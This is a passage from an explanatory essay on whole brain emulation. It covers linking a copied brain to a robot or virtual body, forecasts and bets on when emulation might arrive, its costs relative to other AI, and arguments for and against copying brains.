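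The same experiments replaced the fly's muscles with simulated motors, springs and artificial muscles. The reflex survived in 39 of 40 arrangements. Walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second, depending mainly on how quickly the actuators responded. These results are encouraging for putting a copied brain in a robot, because at least some circuits can tolerate unfamiliar actuators, but they also mean that engineers would have to adjust the walking controller to each body.

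Humanoid robots already have such controllers. Figure's balance network, for example, could keep the robot upright while the copy decided where to go. Hands are harder, because the human brain controls the fingers in much finer detail than ordinary walking. If the controller accepted only commands such as "grasp the glass", most of the copy's skill with its fingers would be lost. A good controller could also make a bad copy appear to work, as it can in a virtual fly. The builders should therefore test the copy by replacing it with a simple menu of commands and checking whether the robot works any worse.

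### Matching nerves to motors

People move a joint with opposing muscles, while a robot usually has one motor per joint. Software could combine the signals to the two muscles so that their difference sets the motor's turning force and their sum sets how stiffly it holds the joint. For example, if the copy activates the muscle that bends the elbow at 30 units and the one that straightens it at 10, the difference is 20 and the sum is 40. Signals of 60 and 40 would produce the same turning force but a much stiffer arm. A real elbow has several muscles whose leverage changes with its angle, so the actual formula would be more complicated.

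The builders would have to calibrate these links while the copy was awake and receiving sensory input. In Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly, stimulating the left DNa01 neuron turned the body to the right when the rest of the network was silent. When smell signals kept the network active, the same stimulation correctly turned the body to the left. The neuron steers partly by reducing activity on one side, so the network must already be active for this to work.

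Brain-computer interfaces, which read a living person's brain through implanted electrodes, show that calibration can work. In 2012, Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman, paralysed by a stroke nearly 15 years earlier, who used a robot arm to drink coffee from a bottle. In a trial that Jennifer Collinger and colleagues reported in 2013, another paralysed woman could move a robot arm freely in three dimensions on the second day of training. After 13 weeks she controlled seven dimensions of movement, including wrist angle and grip, and reached about 92 percent of her targets.

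The interface in the second trial had only 192 electrodes, while software could read every neuron in a copied brain. The software could also take commands directly from the brain's movement areas, as these interfaces do, and so bypass some of the missing spinal cord. But seven dimensions is far fewer than the 20 degrees of freedom in one human hand. These trials relied on living brains that worked normally in the relevant areas, so they don't show whether a copy would produce usable signals.

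The robot's sensors would also have to send signals to the copied brain. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021 that a paralysed man using a robotic arm handled objects faster when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch from its fingers. His median time for a task fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, have at most a couple of dozen electrodes, yet many users learn to understand speech. A copy could probably use crude senses too, though it would need good fingertip sensors for delicate work.

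### Hormones, hunger and breath

A brain also receives signals about the state of its body. Eon Systems points out that a living fly responds differently to the same taste or sight when it is hungry, aroused or ready to lay eggs. A copied human brain would need some substitute for the signals from the stomach, lungs and glands.

Getting a signal wrong could be worse than leaving it out. Neurons in the brainstem monitor carbon dioxide, and a rise produces an urgent need to breathe. If engineers set the simulated level too high, the copy might feel that it was suffocating. They could hold carbon dioxide and blood sugar at healthy values, but other signals should vary, such as cortisol, which normally peaks around waking and falls during the day. Calculating dozens of such values every second would take very little computing, but modelling how the brain's cells respond to them is difficult.

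The copy might not need every sensation from its old body. People whose spinal cord is severed high in the neck lose most feeling below the injury but keep their memories and personality. However, their blood still carries hormones to the brain, and the vagus nerve still connects the brain to the heart and gut, so these cases don't show whether a copy could do without those signals.

### Delays and practice

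The original brain has spent a lifetime learning how long its body takes to respond. Robot wiring carries signals much faster than nerves do, so engineers may need to delay some signals to make the timing feel familiar. They cannot remove delays caused by a distant data centre or a slow motor.

Research on artificial hands gives a rough limit on delay for deliberate movements. Todd Farrell and Richard Weir concluded in 2007 that a prosthesis controller should take no more than about 100 to 125 milliseconds to respond. The robot's local controller would have to handle faster reactions, such as catching a slipping glass. A steady delay should be easier to learn than one that keeps changing. If a network takes 10 to 50 milliseconds to deliver a signal, software can hold every signal until 50 milliseconds have passed.

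Even with good timing, the copy would need practice, as users of implants do. Practice would help only if the copy's synapses changed as a real brain's do, and in response to the right events. Minnick and colleagues trained their virtual fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. The fly learned to turn away, but it did so just as well when the punishment came without the odour. About two thirds of the neurons that should identify odours were active all the time, whereas only 5 to 10 percent respond to an odour in a real fly. After the team weakened one class of connection to 15 percent of its original strength, the fly learned only when the odour and the punishment came together. A human copy with similar faults might learn the wrong things even after weeks of practice.

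### A virtual body or a robot

A virtual body avoids some of these problems because its world can run as slowly as the brain model. If the model ran 65 times slower than real time, as the Fudan University simulation did at its fastest, a glass in a virtual kitchen could fall 65 times more slowly and the copy wouldn't notice. A copy in a robot has to run in real time, because a real glass reaches the floor in about half a second, and in that time the slowed model would simulate less than 8 milliseconds of brain activity.

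Virtual bodies also don't wear out, and their mistakes can't break a real glass or a robot's hand. Their builders can give them as many touch sensors as their computers can handle. The builders can also save the state of the brain and body, try one way of connecting them, and then restart from the same moment to try another.

But errors in a simulated world's physics can distort how a body moves. One of Muñoz Arias' virtual flies seemed to drift sideways when simulated motors drove its legs, because the simulation calculated the physics only every tenth of a millisecond, which was not often enough. The walking and flying tests also used different bodies, so the virtual fly could not take off. A human copy would meet the same kind of physics error in anything that depends on friction, water or soft materials.

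A copy that writes or does mathematics could stay in a virtual body permanently. One meant for a robot could start there while its builders calibrated the connections and made sure it could move without distress. Once in the robot, it would have to relearn whatever the simulator got wrong, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass when washing it.

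## Which path arrives first, and at what cost

Forecasts for the first emulation of a human brain run from the late 2040s to well into the next century. Some forecasters expect other kinds of human-level AI before 2028. The dates are hard to compare because the forecasters were predicting different achievements, and few considered a robot's body.

### When a copied brain might run

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that the computers and scans needed for emulation might be ready in a few decades, and the cell models later. In the magazine's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017), he expected computers as capable as the brain "within a century or so" if people managed to emulate brains.

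Another often-quoted forecast is a 50 percent chance by 2064. Some writers attribute it to Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from a later paper by Sandberg alone. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one it drew random values for:

- the biological detail an emulation needs, usually somewhere near the electrical activity within neurons
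- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- the future price of computing, which follows a curve fitted to past prices and eventually levels off
- the year in which large-scale scanning research begins, at most 30 years away, and the time it takes to succeed, typically about 10 years
- the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, which varies much more

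An emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The median projected date was 2064, and only 2.4 percent of the projected dates fell before 2040.

These figures leave out the 20 percent of futures in which computers never became powerful enough. If those count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40 percent. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists can eventually solve their part of the problem, and he described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The result depends heavily on how the price of computing changes.

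| Price of computing | Median date | Middle half of dates | Futures in which computers never suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Levels off, data from earlier versions of the paper | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Keeps falling at a steady rate | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that computing prices were unlikely to stop falling permanently, and that budgets would grow with the economy. The last row removes the price floor, yet its median is half a century later, because a single steady trend understates how quickly computers improved after 2000. Hanson's point about budgets is stronger. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a project with $100 billion could buy a hundred times as much computing as Sandberg's model allows.

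Computing was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of the futures Sandberg modelled, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If computing came last, people would have plenty of warning, because researchers would emulate small animals first and then wait for more powerful computers. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could be sudden, and computers might already be able to run many copies of an emulated brain. Hanson expected the cell models to come last, and the slow progress on the worm supports his view.

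Max Schons, a co-author of *State of Brain Emulation*, wrote in Asimov Press that a human brain would likely run on a computer in the next few decades. In a longer passage quoted in the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, he expects that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The essay broadly agrees but argues that this first human model would represent a generic brain with fixed synapses, so it could not learn and would not be a copy of any particular person.

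Eon Systems, which made the virtual fly, plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That is very ambitious, because nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, and the male fly's map, with about 1/400 as many neurons, took three years to proofread.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists on when people would create a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median answers were a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. These are not forecasts for emulation, because a conscious chatbot would count and a perfect copy of a person that felt nothing would not. The specialists thought brain simulations were the likeliest kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine learning to produce the first one. Many of them already worked on the subject, so they may have been more inclined than other researchers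 to think conscious computer systems likely.

None of these dates is an estimate of when a human-level robot will arrive. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists simulating a body and its surroundings as one of four essential technologies, but Sandberg's model doesn't include that step.

### When other AI and capable robots might arrive

Two founders of the AI company DeepMind expect human-level AI soon. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expected it in two to three years. The next month, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg. Both men were talking about mental abilities.

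An outside panel was more cautious about a harder test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median answer, assuming this happens this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. The question leaves out plumbers, nurses and cleaners, so even a correct answer would not be a forecast of when human-level robots will arrive.

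The earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers did include physical work, and its median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task is close to Moravec's 2040. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires firms to use the machines as well as engineers to build them, but that hardly explains a 69-year gap. Wording alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years. A similar survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164, so both dates were quickly getting earlier.

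Forecasts about robots are scarce. Sarma and colleagues report that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even for questions that include a robotics test. Passing a set test is much easier than doing nearly all physical work. At the other extreme, Brooks said in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey that robots as intelligent and conscious as people were well over 100 years away, and that robots matching dogs might take 50 to 100. His date depends partly on consciousness, which a robot may not need to do its work. Holson's estimate that home robots are at least six years away is more relevant to buyers, but a useful home robot could still be unable to do most jobs.

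### Possible, most feasible and first

Supporters of brain emulation make three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What must be true | What need not be true |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation is possible | Good enough models of brain units exist, a scan can record what they need, and a computer can run them | That AI is hard to build in other ways |
| Copying is the most feasible path | Emulation is possible and takes less effort than designing a mind or finding the brain's principles | That anybody is paying for it now |
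| Copying comes first | Emulation is possible and somebody completes it before any other path succeeds | That it takes the least effort |

The more feasible path may arrive later if it gets less funding. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If copying a brain cost $50 billion in total and reaching human-level AI by other means cost $5 trillion, copying would be a hundred times cheaper. But at $25 million a year it would take 2,000 years, while the other path, at $500 billion a year, would take ten. Investors would presumably move money to emulation if they believed these figures, but few do.

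Hanson has reasons besides the difficulty of programming for thinking emulation is feasible. In a blog post announcing a bet on the subject, he compared the mind to a city, a language or a legal code. Such systems have accumulated so many useful details that adapting an old one is usually easier than designing a new one. He also argues that much of the economy is arranged to suit human minds, so a machine that inherited such a mind would fit in easily.

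This is a good argument against writing a mind from scratch, but a weaker one against machine learning, which also gets a lot of detail from records of what people write and do. The argument still has some force for skills that people cannot write down or show on video, such as judging how hard to squeeze a wet glass.

Hanson makes a much bolder claim about which comes first. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he wrote that emulations would arrive before human-level AI of the usual kind even if emulations took many centuries, so his estimate of roughly a century was not central to his argument. The website for his book *The Age of Em* predicted that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, so emulated workers would be in high demand for a long time. That prediction now looks very unlikely to come true for mental work, because AI already does much of it and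 even optimists expect a human emulation to take another two decades.

Hanson has bet twice on which path arrives first. One bet, at even odds with Joshua Fox, will be settled when artificial general intelligences control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if minds based on brain emulations then hold most of the machines' share, and Fox wins otherwise. The loser pays the winner whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund at the time of the bet has become. In a borderline case, they will consider whether the winning machines are closer to an emulation of one person's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense.

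Human-level AI could exist for years before anybody won this bet. Eight billion brains, at 10^15 operations per second each, perform 8 × 10^24 operations per second in total. The essay on the AI transition uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equal to 40 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2026. At roughly 10^15 operations per second each, these would perform 4 × 10^22, or 1/200 of the brains' total.

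The other bet, with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, is about whether emulations will come before AGI that engineers build from scratch. In a Metaculus question by Barnett, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance in autumn 2024. A larger group answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), and by October 2025 their combined estimate was 1 percent. Many forecasters on the site think emulation will come second, but they evidently consider it possible, because the median date on a related question about a full human emulation was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207.

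### How AI could speed up copying and make it pointless

AI already traces most of the neurons in wiring maps, and better AI could take over the proofreading, the largest cost of mapping a mouse brain. The essay on the AI transition asks how long a human emulation would take if superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, did all the work that computers can do. Three jobs would still take months:

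- Finding out how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with the original's would take 2 to 4 months, or longer if the first attempt failed.
- Preparing and scanning a human brain would take 2 to 4 months, because chemicals need time to penetrate the tissue however clever the planning is.

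The jobs mostly have to be done one after another. The essay concludes that six months is very optimistic, even with about $10 billion of equipment, and that more than a year is realistic. The wait could be even longer, because checking that a copied person learns normally over several years could take several years unless the copy runs faster than real time.

If superintelligent AI arrived in 2035, a human emulation might follow in 2037. That would be 27 years before Sandberg's median date, but still after the AI. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes emulation more likely to arrive early but less likely to arrive first.

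It also weakens the economic case for building an emulation. In 2008 Hanson expected the first emulation to cost many billions of dollars, its first copy perhaps only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Mass production would then supply cheap skilled labour. His estimate for the first emulation is still plausible. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, which comes to $86 billion for a human brain. The 2026 essay estimates that an efficient set-up using expansion microscopy could scan a human brain for about $4 billion, not counting neuron tracing.

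Running the copy would be the greater problem. The essay estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100 processors, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour each, that is $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The copy might run at up to five times human speed, which would reduce the price of an hour's work to as little as $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior office worker. A robot would gain little from the extra speed because its body moves no faster, so spending one minute washing a glass would use about $670 of computing.

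Even this estimate may be too low. The essay puts the synapses' state at 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes, but 20,000 processors with 80 gigabytes each hold only 1,600 terabytes. Storing all of it would take 37,500 to 62,500 processors and double or triple the price.

If the price of computing halved every two years, $40,000 would fall to $200 in about 15 years. But other AI would get cheaper to run too, so an emulation wouldn't become cheaper relative to its competitors as long as both run on similar chips. The processors needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, by the essay's estimate.

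Engineers might shrink the emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it, though the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. According to the essay, this network could reproduce a person's responses over the next few seconds, but it probably wouldn't capture how memories and beliefs change over years. To produce the training examples, engineers might have to run the full emulation for years, and the copied person might live through all that time.

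Research on emulation could help AI in return, which worries some people who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving 5 to 95 percent of the problems would mainly make AI more capable. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader mostly agreed but made an exception for some projects that map whole brains. The effect is probably small in either direction. The essay on the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would speed up AI by about a day, and would bring emulation forward by about a week and a half once AGI existed.

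### Reasons to copy a brain anyway

The main remaining argument for emulation is that a faithful copy of a person would care about the same things as the original, even though nobody knows how to specify everything people care about. The essay on the AI transition describes three ways to use this. Developers could copy trusted people and have them supervise AI, make a copied person gradually more intelligent until it surpassed other AI, or keep a copy to study as an example of human values.

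Its objections to supervision are strong. A copy would probably arrive too late and cost too much, and a small error in how its synapses change could act like a drug and leave the copied supervisor "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human ever has, and nobody can be sure that a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in them. Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that emulations could be selfish or even malevolent.

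Making a copy more intelligent is riskier still, because it means changing the brain far more than any drug does. The builders would have copied the brain without understanding it, so they would struggle to predict the side effects. The essay also argues that developers can see inside AI systems more easily than inside people. This advantage depends on how well researchers can interpret the numbers in a network, which are easy to see but hard to understand.

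Researchers would need only one or a few emulations to study as specimens, but one person's values do not represent everyone's. The essay argues that interviews, experiments and language models trained on human writing can reveal much the same things more cheaply, without killing anyone for a scan. It deliberately does not address whether emulations would be worth having after advanced AI arrives. By then, its objections about timing would no longer apply, and cheaper computing could answer some of its objections about cost.

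Some people want to survive as a copy, which no kind of AI other than brain emulation can offer them. In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, Martine Rothblatt, who founded a movement that promotes using technology to overcome human limits, predicted that computerised versions of people would insist they were still alive after their bodies had died. This would prove little, since a faithful copy would say so whether or not the original had survived. But people who want to survive this way may be willing to pay for emulation even if the copies never do any useful work.

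Neither reason requires a robot, because an emulation could supervise work, be studied or let a person survive while staying in a virtual body. A company that wants a machine to wash glasses has to compare copying a brain with other ways to get the software.

| | Direct coding, including machine learning | Learning from brain organisation | Copying a specific brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Reliable skill across most physical work, with little training for each new job | Principles that cover the whole brain, and a capable robot that uses them | A human wiring map, cell models, rules for learning, and a calibrated link to a body |
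| What researchers have demonstrated | Folding clothes in unfamiliar homes with 99% success, and a range of chores with 56% | Spaun's eight tasks, image recognition based on the visual cortex, robot arms that adapt to new weights | A map of a fly's nervous system, and models that predict some of a fly's responses |
| Cost | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year for AI as a whole; $1 billion for Figure's planned recordings of chores | No reliable estimate | Tens of billions to build, by Schons's estimate; $40,000 an hour or more to run on current chips |
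| Dated forecasts | Mental work: before 2028 (Legg, 65% chance) to 2050 (expert panel). Every task: 2047 (AI researchers) | None separate from those for AI in general | Late 2040s (Schons), 2064 (Sandberg), 2073 (Metaculus), about 2117 (Hanson) |
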